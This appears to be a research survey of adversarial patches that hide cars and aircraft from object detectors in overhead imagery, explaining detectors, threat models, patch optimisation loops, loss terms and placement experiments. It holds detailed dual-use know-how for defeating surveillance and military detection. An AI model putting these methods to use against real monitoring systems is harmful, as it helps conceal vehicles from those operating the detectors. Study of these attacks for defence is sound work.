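# Adversarial patches that hide vehicles and aircraft from detectors in drone and aerial imagery

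## Detectors for overhead imagery and how a patch can hide an object from them

An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to a limited area, printed on a sheet or pasted into a digital image, whose colours are computed to make a neural network err. The patches discussed here are placed on or near cars and aircraft to keep an object detector from finding the vehicle in pictures taken from a drone, an aircraft or a satellite. An object detector is a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and scores each box, and the patch works by lowering the score for the vehicle. People can still see the vehicle, because the patch covers only part of it or none of it, and the patch itself is usually gaudy.

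*Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) considers patches as military camouflage. A camouflage net is hard to spread over something as large as a plane, and a smaller printed sheet might work instead. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines how badly a sheet of printed paper could disrupt software that analyses satellite images.

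### From pixels to boxes

Patch attacks in the literature mostly target detectors of the YOLO family, and the original YOLO has the simplest detection procedure. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Each cell predicts two boxes, each with a confidence score, which gives 98 boxes in all. In training, the target for that score is zero when the cell holds no object. Otherwise it is the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the true one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

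*YOLOv3* (2018) describes a later version, which Du and colleagues attacked. This version predicts boxes at three scales, with three boxes per grid cell. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, one score per class, and an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the box contains an object. An image of 1,024 by 1,920 pixels yields 120,960 boxes, according to *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019). The same calculation gives 4,032 boxes for a tile of 256 by 256 pixels, the size of the car images Du and colleagues trained their detector on.

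Almost all of these boxes contain only asphalt or grass, so the software filters them in two steps. It first discards every box that scores below a detection threshold, which Du and colleagues set at 0.5 and Adhikari and colleagues at 0.4. An object left with no box counts as missed. The second step, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates, since several boxes usually remain on the same car. The software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount (an IoU of 0.4 for Du and colleagues), and goes on to the next car. This step is harder in overhead images. According to *High-Frequency Semantics and Geometric Priors for End-to-End Detection Transformers* (2025), it is sensitive to the chosen setting and prone to mistakes where objects stand close together, as cars do in a car park.

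To hide a car, a patch has to push the score of every box on it below the threshold. If it lowered only the best box's score, the merging step would keep the second-best box. This is why patches are usually computed by lowering the highest objectness score in the image. Once every box is below the threshold, the car is absent from the output, with no false label or misplaced box.

### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

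YOLO, Redmon and colleagues' one-stage detector, predicts boxes and classes in a single pass through one network. It uses features from the whole image to predict each box, which is likely one reason a pattern beside a car can change the car's score.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. The first network slides over a map of image features and scores nine reference boxes at every position for objectness, defined as whether a box belongs to any of the object classes rather than to the background. The best boxes, about 300 per image, go as proposals to a second network, which classifies each one and corrects its box. A patch can therefore hide a car by keeping it from becoming a proposal or by making the second network classify the proposal as background.

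*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that uses neither reference boxes nor merging. It is built on the transformer, a network design in which every part of the input can influence every other part. DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions, far more than the number of objects in a typical image, and each prediction is either a box with a class or the label "no object". Training pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, so the network learns not to produce duplicates. DETR has no separate objectness score, so a patch must change a car's prediction to "no object" to hide the car. In 2020 DETR did worse than Faster R-CNN on small objects, a serious weakness for overhead imagery.

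In this literature, a detector described as "transformer-based" may use a transformer only to extract features. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) includes a "Transformer-based" detector among its ten targets, but its transformer is Swin, a feature extractor that can be used in a conventional detector. Results on it therefore provide little evidence about DETR and its descendants.

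The choice of detector family depends on where the system runs. *Small Object Detection Model with Spatial Laplacian Pyramid Attention* (2026) reports that two-stage detectors tend to be more accurate and so are more common in aerial research, though the gap has narrowed. Computing power is scarce on board a drone, and *Generative Spatiotemporal Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a shift there to YOLO and DETR models. *YOLO26* (2025) presents a newer version of YOLO that produces non-redundant boxes directly, without a merging step. Patch researchers have been slower to adopt newer detectors. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) still chose YOLOv3, partly because its explicit objectness score makes an attack easy to analyse. That is a fair reason for a laboratory study, but it is unclear how well their results apply to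 a detector installed this year.

### How overhead images differ from street-level ones

An object's size in pixels depends on the image's ground sample distance, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, computed patches for a square panel two metres wide at a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres, so the panel spans about 36 pixels. At 30 centimetres, which is typical of sharp commercial satellite images, it would span about seven. According to *TOGBench* (2026), objects of a few pixels are difficult for detectors because they carry little information about their appearance and are easily lost against the background. A coarser image therefore makes a small car easier to miss, but it also shrinks the patch's pattern by the same factor.

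Overhead images also differ in orientation. Cars and people appear upright in a street photograph, but a plane seen from above can point in any direction, so Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patches through the full 360 degrees while computing them. The distance adds haze, weather and changes of light between the object and the camera, and a drone changes its altitude and angle during a flight. Overhead frames also tend to be crowded, so one patch can rarely affect everything in view. The attacker does have one advantage over street level, because a car's roof is flat and faces the camera, and a stiff printed sheet lies better on it than a patch does on a T-shirt.

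### Who sees the picture, and what the attacker knows

Drones collect more footage than people can watch. Adhikari and colleagues expect that a detector will normally process the images first, and a human operator will then confirm or reject its detections and use them as cues for a closer look. They estimate that this could reduce manual inspection by several orders of magnitude.

An operator who reviews only the detector's output can remove false alarms but can't spot missed aircraft, so a patch can work even if any person would notice it at once in the image. Operators also tend to set a high confidence threshold to keep false alarms rare, which means the patch doesn't have to lower an object's score as much to hide it. This argument assumes that nobody looks through the raw images and that no second detector searches for the patches themselves, a countermeasure that Van Etten (2022) tested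 in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*.

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The one in Du and colleagues' paper has become more or less standard, and Woo and Lee adopted nearly the same one five years later. In this model, the attacker wants a trained car detector to miss the cars in one chosen place. He can compute patches, print them and lay them on or around the cars, but he cannot alter the image after the camera has recorded it. This restriction distinguishes a physical attack from a digital one, which edits pixels directly and assumes access to the image files.

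The attacker is assumed to know the detector's architecture, trained parameters and loss function, and in some cases its training data. Du and colleagues defend this white-box assumption by arguing that an attacker might know the detector comes from an open-source release, or might obtain a copy and reverse-engineer it. They also argue that the assumption gives the worst case for the defender.

I think later researchers often accept the second reason too easily, quoting a worst case as if it were a forecast.

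 Woo and Lee are more careful than that, and call their white-box setting an upper bound on the detector's vulnerability.

Other researchers doubt that attackers would have white-box access in practice. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) notes that white-box attacks require the detector's architecture and trained weights, and may be infeasible in many situations. Adhikari and colleagues concede that nobody on the ground knows beforehand which detector will analyse the footage. A black-box attack does not need the architecture or weights. *ColorFD* (2026) presents one that submits images to the detector and uses only its outputs, and calls this closer to real deployment. It is closer, but being able to query someone else's surveillance software repeatedly is still a good deal of access. The remaining option is transfer, in which the attacker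 computes the patch on their own detector and hopes it works on another.

Du and colleagues' attacker knows the detector and has the further advantage of pictures of the site from above. The researchers computed their patches using 780 images of a side street, taken from the tenth floor of a building, and 500 images of a car park, taken from a drone at 60 metres. They then tested the printed patches in those same two places.

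### From classifiers to aircraft and cars

Adversarial patches began with image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. Brown and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) that a single conspicuous sticker could dominate a classifier's output whatever else was in the scene. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé applied the idea to detectors in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), where YOLOv2 failed to detect a person holding a printed cardboard square in front of their body.

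Adhikari and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, applied that method to aircraft in 2020. They pasted the patches into existing images and did not print any. In 2021, Du and colleagues printed patches and photographed them on and around real cars from a drone and a tall building. They described this as one of the first such demonstrations in aerial scenes. Lian and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the existing physical attacks on aerial detectors all derived from the method of Thys and colleagues, and Van Etten's software is a modified version of that group's code. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed methods would be.

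### The image sets

Five public image sets recur in the experiments.

- DOTA (2018) holds 2,806 large images from Google Earth and satellites, with 188,282 labelled objects in 15 classes and a ground sample distance that varies from image to image.
- RSOD (2017) is much smaller, at 976 images and 6,950 objects in four classes, and Lian and colleagues computed their patches on its aircraft images.
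- COWC, short for Cars Overhead With Context, shows cars from above at 15 centimetres per pixel; Du and colleagues used a version with 25,384 tiles, each covering a square of ground about 38 metres wide.
- xView (2018) consists of satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel, with about a million labelled objects in 60 classes.
- VisDrone has 6,471 training images from drones at many altitudes and angles, hence no single ground sample distance, and its labelled boxes have a median extent of only 34 pixels.

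### Measuring an attack

Detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Raising the threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall. AP summarises the two over all thresholds in one number, and mAP is the mean AP over the classes. A successful patch lowers AP, but the score without a patch differs between studies. Adhikari and colleagues and Lian and colleagues treat the detector's own boxes on the clean images as the truth, so the clean score is 100 per cent by definition. Woo and Lee's detector starts from 56 per cent. A fall to 40 per cent would therefore be a drop of 60 points in the first two studies and 16 points in the third.

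AP also depends on how well the boxes fit and on how the merging step behaves, so Du and colleagues devised measures that follow the objectness score itself. For edited images they use the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). With *s* for a car's score in the clean image and *ŝ* for its score in the same image with the patch pasted in,

AORR = mean of (*s* − *ŝ*) / *s* over the detected cars.

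A higher AORR means a stronger attack. An AORR of 0.4 means that the cars' objectness scores fall by 40 per cent on average, not that 40 per cent of the cars vanish. At a detection threshold of 0.5, a car whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.57 would still be detected, while one whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 would not.

Real footage offers no such pairs, because between one flight and the next the light, the angle and the car's position all shift a little. The objectness score ratio (OSR) therefore compares averages:

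OSR = mean score in footage with the printed patch / mean score in footage without it.

A lower OSR means a stronger attack. In their car park tests, Du and colleagues reported an OSR of 0.746 for a white car and 0.208 for a blue one. Suppose a car scores 0.90 without a patch and the detection threshold is 0.5. An OSR of 0.746 would lower the score to 0.67, and the detector would still find the car. An OSR of 0.208 would lower it to 0.19, and the detector would miss it. To hide this car, a patch would need an OSR below about 0.56, which means cutting the score by more than about 44%.

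An average score can also hide variation between frames. A mean of 0.67 could come from a steady 0.67, or from scores of 0.90 in half the frames and 0.44 in the rest, in which case the detector keeps losing the car. The normalised detection rate accounts for this by taking the share of frames in which the car scores at or above the threshold with the patch and dividing it by the same share without the patch. A value of 1 means the patch made no difference to the detection rate, and 0 means the detector never found the car with the patch.

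None of these figures separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of simply covering the car. Separating them requires a random-pattern control, a patch of equal size filled with random pixels. The effect of random patches varies widely between studies. In Lian and colleagues' tests on aircraft, they lowered YOLOv2's AP from 100 to 94 per cent, while the patch computed against that detector lowered it to 6. In Woo and Lee's edited images, a random patch on the roof cut mAP from 56 to 20 per cent and the computed patch cut it to 6, so random pixels alone produced 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee conclude that the drop is mainly due to the computed pattern. Their objectness figures support this, with an AORR of 29 per cent for the random patch and 73 for the computed one, but their mAP figures for the roof patch do not.

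Shrestha and colleagues measure the success rate of an ordinary, unoptimised printed design of the same size and subtract it from that of the patch. In their simulated city, they tested the detector RetinaNet, to which the attacker had full access. The patch hid 5.3 per cent of the vehicles RetinaNet had previously found, and the ordinary design hid 3.4 per cent.

Lian and colleagues omit the control for patches placed outside the aircraft, reasoning that these patches don't cover it. Woo and Lee's results suggest that such patches need the control too, since strips of random pixels placed around a car, but not on it, reduced mAP from 56 to 27 per cent.

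## How a patch pattern is computed

A computed patch starts as a rectangle of random colours, like its random-pixel control. Software then changes the colours a little at a time, over thousands of images, to lower the detector's scores for the vehicles. This is much like training a neural network, except that the network stays fixed and only the patch changes.

### The optimisation loop

The roof patch of Du and colleagues is 200 pixels by 160, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the software has 96,000 numbers to choose. It first needs to know where the cars are. The researchers ran the detector on their own unedited pictures, kept every box that scored at least 0.5, and deleted the false ones by hand. Adhikari and colleagues used the boxes that came with the DOTA images. The loop then repeats five steps:

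1. The software takes a batch of training images and pastes a copy of the current patch at every marked vehicle.
2. It alters the copies at random in size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise.
3. It runs the frozen detector on the edited images and reads off the objectness scores.
4. It computes a loss, a single number that is lower the better the patch hides the vehicles.
5. It works backwards through the detector to find, for each colour value in the patch, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the value in the direction that lowers it.

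The slopes found in step 5 make up the gradient, and the whole procedure is gradient descent. It requires that a small change in a patch pixel produce a small, calculable change in the loss. Pasting, resizing and rotating the patch all meet this requirement, as does the detector. All the vehicles in an image carry the same patch, so a correction from one car changes the pattern on the others too.

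Adhikari and colleagues computed each patch by going through about 2,200 images 200 times, which took about 30 hours on one graphics card. The same pattern can be used on any plane, so hiding another one only requires printing another copy.

In Du and colleagues' version the loss for one image is

L = S + δ · NPS + γ · TV,

where S is the objectness term, NPS (the non-printability score) penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce, and TV (total variation) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights are δ = 0.01 and γ = 2.5. Lian and colleagues use the same two weights and say they took them from Thys and colleagues, whose camera looked at people from across a room or a street.

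A pattern computed to work on every vehicle is much weaker than one computed for a single image. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on a segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. They took 24 views of vehicles from nearly overhead and computed a separate patch for each, with no limits on colour or detail. These patches erased 47 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the patch, while one patch computed on 855 training views erased 6.5 per cent. The single-view patches are useless to an attacker, who would need the exact photograph in advance, but they show that a patch can disrupt the network's output far beyond its own edges. An image in which a patch hides everything around it may therefore show a pattern fitted to that image alone.

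### Highest score or average score

Du and colleagues define S as the highest objectness score anywhere in the image. If three cars score 0.95, 0.60 and 0.50, S is 0.95 and the gradient depends only on the first car, because a small change in the other two scores would not change S. Once the first car's score falls below 0.60, the gradient depends on the second car instead. This suits an attacker who wants the detector to report nothing. The drawback is that a single car whose score is hard to lower can determine every update from an image. A false detection on a shed, which the patch can barely influence, can do the same.

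Lian and colleagues instead average the scores of all boxes that remain after the merging step. In the example, S is 0.68, and all three cars contribute to the gradient. They argue that using only the highest score discards the detector's information about the other objects, and that averaging gives stronger patches in fewer steps.

The average also has a bias, which comes from how detectors compute their scores. In YOLOv3, a logistic function converts the network's raw output to a score between 0 and 1, and its curve flattens towards both ends. Its slope at a score *s* is *s*(1 − *s*), which is about 0.05 for the car at 0.95 and 0.25 for the car at 0.50. The same small change in raw output therefore moves the second car's score about five times as far. The average gives equal weight to a given drop in either car's score, so the optimisation focuses most on lowering the scores of the cars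 that were already closest to being missed.

A second problem is that Lian and colleagues discard boxes scoring below 0.4 while computing the patch, as they do when testing it. Once a car's score drops to 0.39, it is left out of the average, so the computation stops lowering it. The car counts as hidden, but a slight change in light could make the detector find it again. The highest-score loss has no such cut-off and keeps lowering scores that are already under the threshold.

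It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice. Lian and colleagues compare their complete method with that of Thys and colleagues, but the two differ in more than the objectness term, so the comparison doesn't isolate that term's effect. The Lian method usually performs better, but against YOLOv5n, a small member of the YOLO family, its on-object patch left AP at 84 per cent, while the older patch lowered it to 77. The evidence for speed is a set of pictures taken every 200 steps, in which the Lian patch comes to resemble its finished form sooner. The pictures show that the pattern settles early, but not that it is effective.

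Shrestha and colleagues use a third design, which averages the network's vehicle response over the vehicle's area and ignores any part already below a set level. They also tried removing the flattening effect by working on the raw output, but this hardly changed the share of vehicles hidden from their segmentation network, which was 13.6 per cent, against 14.7 per cent with the ordinary scores. The bias described above may therefore be milder than expected from the slopes, at least for that network.

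Neither the highest nor the average objectness score includes the class scores. Lian and colleagues explain that lowering the score for "aircraft" tends to raise the score for another class. The detector would then still draw a box around the plane, but with the wrong label.

### Hiding true boxes and adding false ones

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, took a different route and maximised the detector's entire training loss. Training makes this number small, and every kind of mistake makes it larger, whether the detector misses an object, names it wrongly, misplaces its box or draws a box around nothing. Their update rule is

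P ← clip(P + α · sign(gradient)).

The update moves every colour value in the patch up or down by the same small amount, α, then clips the result to the displayable range of 0 to 1.

Lee and Kolter were improving on an earlier attack, DPatch, which left out the clipping and so produced colours that no screen or printer could show. DPatch also had a different aim, which was to lower the loss for a false answer in which the patch was the only object. Lee and Kolter suspected that a detector could come close to this answer by detecting the patch while still detecting everything else. With clipping applied to both attacks and a threshold of 0.5, DPatch cut YOLOv3's mAP on everyday photographs from 41 to 27 per cent, and their own patch cut it to 7 per cent. Their patch could lie anywhere in the image. They reported that real objects vanished from the output, and showed the same with a printed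 patch in front of a webcam.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues used the same attack on Faster R-CNN in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), but got a different result with overhead images. Faster R-CNN's training loss is the sum of four parts. The first stage's two parts measure errors in judging whether a box holds an object (objectness) and in positioning the proposed box. The second stage's two parts measure errors in classifying the object and in positioning the final box. As the patches developed, the classification loss grew most, the objectness loss also rose, and the position loss for the final boxes fell.

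The edited images showed many false boxes inside the patch. A patch computed on satellite images suppressed real objects in other satellite images, but on the aerial COWC images it mostly added false boxes and the real cars stayed detected. The clearest case is a detector that Hartnett and colleagues trained on drone photographs of a single military vehicle in the desert:

| Patch pasted into the images | mAP | Average recall |
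|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Random pixels | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Computed patch | 0.02 | 0.73 |

Precision and mAP collapsed because confident false boxes now outranked the true one. The detector still put a box on the vehicle nearly as often as before, though recall somewhat overstates its performance because it counts true boxes even when their scores are low. The attack can also make a detector miss almost every object. On the detector trained on COWC, the larger patch cut recall from 0.62 to 0.01, although random pixels of the same size alone cut it to 0.38.

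A low mAP does not by itself mean that vehicles are hidden, since false boxes also lower it. An analyst who receives twenty false boxes and one true one still has a reason to look at the image. Hartnett and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to put a patch that creates false boxes on the vehicle one wants to hide, because the boxes would appear on top of it. Du and colleagues' objectness term discourages false boxes, because a new, confident one would raise the highest score in the image and therefore the loss.

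The reason false boxes appeared so readily in overhead images is not settled. One likely reason is that these images are mostly background, so a patch trained with a loss over the whole image has many more places to add an object than to remove one. Shrestha and colleagues found something similar in segmentation. When they trained the patch to cause any wrong label anywhere in the frame, it hid no vehicles, and the share of background labelled as vehicle rose from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. They attributed this to the weight of background far from the patch. This was a single run of 1,000 steps, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

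### Random changes to the patch

If the software always pasted the patch at the same size, angle and brightness, the pattern could depend on details that would never recur in the physical world. The random changes in step 2 prevent this by averaging the loss over many versions of the patch, so the pattern keeps only features that work across most of them. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

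| | Size | Rotation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | close to the patch's real size in the scene | up to 20° either way | brightness and noise up to ±0.1, contrast 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| Adhikari and colleagues | in proportion to the plane | full circle | contrast and noise |
| Lee and Kolter | 80 to 120 pixels in a 416-pixel image | up to 10° either way, with a tilt of up to 5° | brightness 0.4 to 1.6 times |

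Each random change simulates a way the patch may look different to the camera than it did on the computer. Du and colleagues vary size and angle to account for errors in printing and placing the sheet, and brightness, contrast and noise to account for the printer's colour errors and the lighting. They also tried synthetic weather, which did not help. Hartnett and colleagues computed most of their patches without random changes and one with random resizing only, so their results are a weak guide to how well the attack works with the usual random changes.

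The patches that Adhikari and colleagues rotated through the full circle came out as mostly circular patterns, which they attribute to the rotation. A stripe that lowers a plane's score when it runs along the wings may have no effect after a quarter-turn, or may even raise the score, so over thousands of random angles the corrections that would build a stripe largely cancel. A ring looks the same from every angle, so the corrections that build it add up.

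Using a full ring of angles also rules out patterns that work in only one direction. Du and colleagues' narrower range allows such patterns, which is reasonable when the attacker knows how the cars are parked and where the camera will be, but a drone may arrive on any heading. Neither study computed patches with both ranges, so they don't show how much effectiveness a patch loses by covering every angle.

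### Printable colours

The non-printability score comes from a 2016 attack on face recognition that used printed eyeglass frames. Du and colleagues define it as

NPS = Σ over pixels of min ‖p − c‖, with *c* ranging over the printable colours.

For each pixel, the software measures the distance in red-green-blue space to the nearest colour in a list of printable colours, then adds up these distances across the patch. The total is zero if the patch contains only listed colours.

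The weight of 0.01 gives the NPS term little influence. Taken literally, the formulas add up values over tens of thousands of pixels. For a patch of random colours, the TV sum alone would be roughly 50,000, and an objectness score of at most 1 would be negligible by comparison. The published weights make sense only if the software divides the sums by the size of the patch. The largest possible distance between two colours is then about 1.7, so the weighted NPS term cannot exceed 0.02. That penalty is too small to prevent the patch from using a bright unprintable colour that appreciably lowers the objectness score. Woo and Lee acknowledge that they kept the weight fixed and did not test its effect.

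Another weakness is that the list of colours is usually not specific to any one printer. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared the printed colours with the requested ones. The median error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just visible, and the printed colours were 46 per cent less vivid on average. They then made printability a hard rule by having the software replace each colour, at every step, with the nearest one the printer had produced.

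Limiting the patch to real printer colours weakened it against two of the four detectors, by 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of vehicles hidden. Against the other two, the difference was too small to call. But the patches had little effect on these detectors to begin with, hiding at most 2.6 per cent more vehicles than an ordinary printed design of the same size. On three of six conventional segmentation networks, the patch with real printer colours was the stronger one, consistently over three runs. The researchers suspected that a duller or smaller palette helped, but tests of eleven further patches supported neither idea. The particular hues mattered more. Patches made with three random palettes, with the same number of colours and about the same lightness and vividness, hid between 3.5 and 13.6 per cent of vehicles. The researchers leave the reason open.

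### Smoothness

Total variation measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. For each colour channel,

TV = Σ √[(p(u,v) − p(u+1,v))² + (p(u,v) − p(u,v+1))²],

where *p(u,v)* is the value at row *u* and column *v*. A plain sheet scores zero and random speckle scores high. The usual justification is physical, since a camera cannot pick up sharp differences between tiny neighbouring dots. With the division by patch size, a random patch starts at about 0.5, which the weight of 2.5 raises to about 1.3. That is as large as any objectness score, so this term has real influence from the start.

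Woo and Lee varied the weight for strips placed around a car, and measured the objectness reduction in edited images without printing anything:

| TV weight γ | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AORR, per cent | 33 | 81 | 79 | 76 | 73 | 54 | 47 |

Without a smoothness term, the computed strips did only slightly better than random ones, which reached 21 per cent. Giving the term a moderate weight more than doubled the effect. The difference between weights of 1.0 and 2.5 is too small to tell which is better, and Woo and Lee preferred 2.5 partly because the patch looked less unnatural.

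The paper attributes the poor result at zero to the patch lacking the regular structure it needs for stable physical use. That cannot fully explain the result, because these patches were tested only in digitally edited images. There, a penalty that only made printing easier should have made the patches less effective, or at best made no difference.

Part of the answer is that edited images lose fine detail too. The software shrinks a strip 400 pixels long to fit beside a car, and then shrinks the whole picture to 256 pixels across before the detector receives it. Most of the patch's fine texture disappears on the way. Shrestha and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If a patch *s* metres wide has *R* pixels across, and one image pixel covers *g* metres of ground, then the number of patch pixels that fall within one image pixel, counted along one side, is

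ρ = R · g / s.

The two-metre patch is 256 pixels across. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per image pixel, each image pixel spans about 7 patch pixels (ρ ≈ 7). Speckle finer than that never reaches the detector, so smoothing it away does not weaken the patch.

This explains why the penalty does no harm, but not why it helps. The more likely reason is that smoothing makes the search easier. The penalty makes neighbouring pixels change together. Without it, the software has to correct tens of thousands of values separately, and those that receive only weak or contradictory corrections stay near their random starting colours. This fits the low score without the penalty, which is close to that of random strips. It also fits a result from Shrestha and colleagues, who found that moderately smooth patches were the strongest after 400 steps but had lost that advantage after 3,000. If the same holds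 for detectors, a longer run without the penalty should close much of the gap. Woo and Lee did not test this, and their experiment covers only strips around the car, computed with synthetic weather.

At the other end of the table, with a weight of 40, the strips are almost a single colour, yet they still lower objectness by 47 per cent, more than half the best result. Shrestha and colleagues found a comparable effect in segmentation. A plain grey square hid 8.2 per cent of vehicles and their computed patch hid 12.7 per cent, while the ordinary printed design they normally used as a control hid only 0.1 per cent. A plain sheet in a well-chosen colour is therefore also worth running as a control, and it may be harder to beat than random pixels.

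### Newer changes to the loop

Woo and Lee describe a method by Chen and colleagues (2024) that uses image harmonisation, which adjusts the patch's colours to match its surroundings. This is meant to make the patch in the edited image look more like the printed one will on the ground. Li and colleagues (2025) compute a patterned ground to go beneath the object and try to keep the patch small as well as effective. They look for Pareto-efficient solutions, meaning that no smaller patch would work as well and no patch of the same size would work better.

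Shrestha and colleagues mention that Deng and colleagues make an aerial patch look like rust, so that a person would take it for weathering, and that Hu and colleagues create the patch with a generative model, a network that produces images. When a generator makes the patch, the gradient adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels, so the pattern stays within the range of images the generator can produce.

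Shrestha and colleagues revise the loop itself most thoroughly, imposing the physical limits at every step. Their software blurs away detail too fine for the camera at the chosen altitude, evens out colour without softening the edges of the design, allows only measured printer colours, and keeps the patch close to an ordinary printed design. It also varies the paper's reflectance, the ink, the gloss and the lighting at random. To measure the effect of the limits, they compared an unrestricted patch with a fully restricted one, both 1.2 metres wide and computed in the same number of steps. The number of values the software could choose fell from 196,608 to 378, and the share of vehicles hidden from the segmentation network fell from 4.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Most of the drop in hidden vehicles probably comes from losing detail and staying close to an existing design, since swapping one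 set of printer colours for another had made a modest difference, but the experiment does not separate these effects.

They also found that one low success rate came from a failed search for a pattern. A patch computed against a network built on the Swin transformer hid only 0.5 per cent of vehicles, about the same as the control, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the transformer resisted the attack. But the loss had risen over the 3,000 steps instead of falling. After the researchers rewrote the loss and the way the software chose colours, the patch hid 5.9 per cent. Readers could not detect such a failure in a study that reports only the final success rate.

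## Patch size and position: on, beside or around the object

Researchers choose a patch's size and position before optimisation, which changes only its colours. A pattern optimised for one layout may be much less effective in another. Placement also affects how a result can be interpreted, because a patch on top of a plane covers part of it, and this can lower the detector's score even if the patch is plain grey. A patch on the ground beside the plane covers none of it, so any effect must come through the plane's surroundings.

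### Five layouts on aircraft

Adhikari and colleagues compared five patch layouts on planes in the DOTA images. They cut the images into squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, then computed the patches on about 2,200 squares containing planes and tested them on another 850. The detector was YOLOv2, already trained on DOTA. For each layout, they computed a separate patch and made a random-pattern control.

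The study gives patch sizes as fractions of the box around the plane. The large patch is 0.2 times the box's width and height, or 4 per cent of its area. The small patch is 0.1 times the width and height, or 1 per cent of the area. On an airliner 40 metres long with a wingspan of 36 metres, the large patch would still measure 8 by 7.2 metres and the small one 4 by 3.6 metres.

| Layout | Share of box area | AP with random pixels | AP with computed patch |
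|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch on the plane | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small patch on the plane | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large patch beside the plane | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| Large pattern shrunk to the small size, on the plane | 1% | 94.0% | about 70% |

The large patch hides planes almost completely. At a threshold where one detection in five is a false alarm, YOLOv2 found none of the planes that carried it. But a patch of random pixels of the same size also lowered AP by 48 points, a large drop for a patch that covers 4 per cent of the bounding box. This is probably because the box includes open ground between the wings and the tail, so a patch on the fuselage covers a larger share of the plane than of the box.

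The small patch gives clearer evidence of the pattern's effect, since random pixels of that size lowered detection performance by only 6 points. In an image of jet fighters from the paper, the jets that YOLOv2 still detected with random patches scored between 0.45 and 0.78, and it missed one at 0.23. With computed patches, the scores were between 0.01 and 0.04, except for one at 0.14. All of these are well below the detection threshold of 0.4, so lowering it modestly would not make YOLOv2 detect the jets.

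The large pattern removed 89 per cent of the AP that its control left, and the small pattern removed 60 per cent. Adhikari and colleagues suggest that the small pattern is more powerful relative to its control, because it lowered AP by 56 points from the control's level, compared with 47 for the large one. But the large patch's control left only 52 points of AP, so the large pattern could not have removed more than that.

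By the same calculation, the patch beside the plane removed 16 per cent. This patch doesn't cover the plane, and the control caused a loss of only one point, so almost all of the loss comes from the pattern. The effect is real but weak for hiding a plane.

The fourth layout put two patches on the plane, each 0.075 times the box on a side, because two small sheets may lie better on an uneven surface than one large sheet. Together they cover slightly more area than the single small patch, 1.1 per cent of the box against 1 per cent, but they did not hide planes any better. This may be partly due to resolution. If a plane is 60 pixels across in the image, the single patch is 6 pixels wide and each of the pair only 4.5, which leaves less room for a pattern. The fifth layout, a small patch with a penalty on strong colours, lowered AP much less than the ordinary small patch.

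For the last row of the table, the researchers ran an extra test, shrinking the pattern computed for the large size and pasting it in at the small size. AP fell to 24 points below the control, compared with 56 points below for the pattern computed at the small size. Both cover the same part of the plane, so the difference must come from the patterns themselves. Planes in DOTA vary in size, so the large pattern was computed at many pixel sizes, but always at the same size relative to the plane. Its effect may depend on that proportion, or its finer detail may disappear when the software shrinks it.

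A patch printed for one type of aircraft could have the same problem on a bigger one. In *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call uneven performance across object scales a basic limitation of earlier attacks, and they optimise a single patch to work over a continuous range of scales. The shrunken pattern of 2020 is an early example of that limitation.

### How the surroundings affect a score

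The asphalt around a car can contribute to the car's objectness score because a detector does not process the contents of each box separately. Its first layer computes each value from a few neighbouring pixels, and each later layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so the area of the image that affects a single value grows from layer to layer. For a 256-pixel image tile, the coarsest of YOLOv3's three grids has 8 by 8 cells, each 32 pixels wide. At 15 centimetres per pixel, as in the COWC images, a cell spans 4.8 metres of ground, about the length of a car, and its values depend on a much wider area.

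Training determines how much a detector relies on an object's surroundings. Cars in the training images stand on roads and in parking bays, and planes stand on aprons. A network that uses these regularities makes fewer mistakes, especially on small objects, whose pixels carry little information. Woo and Lee list the cues that a pattern around a car could disturb: road texture, car park structure, shadows, and the contrast between the car and the ground next to it.

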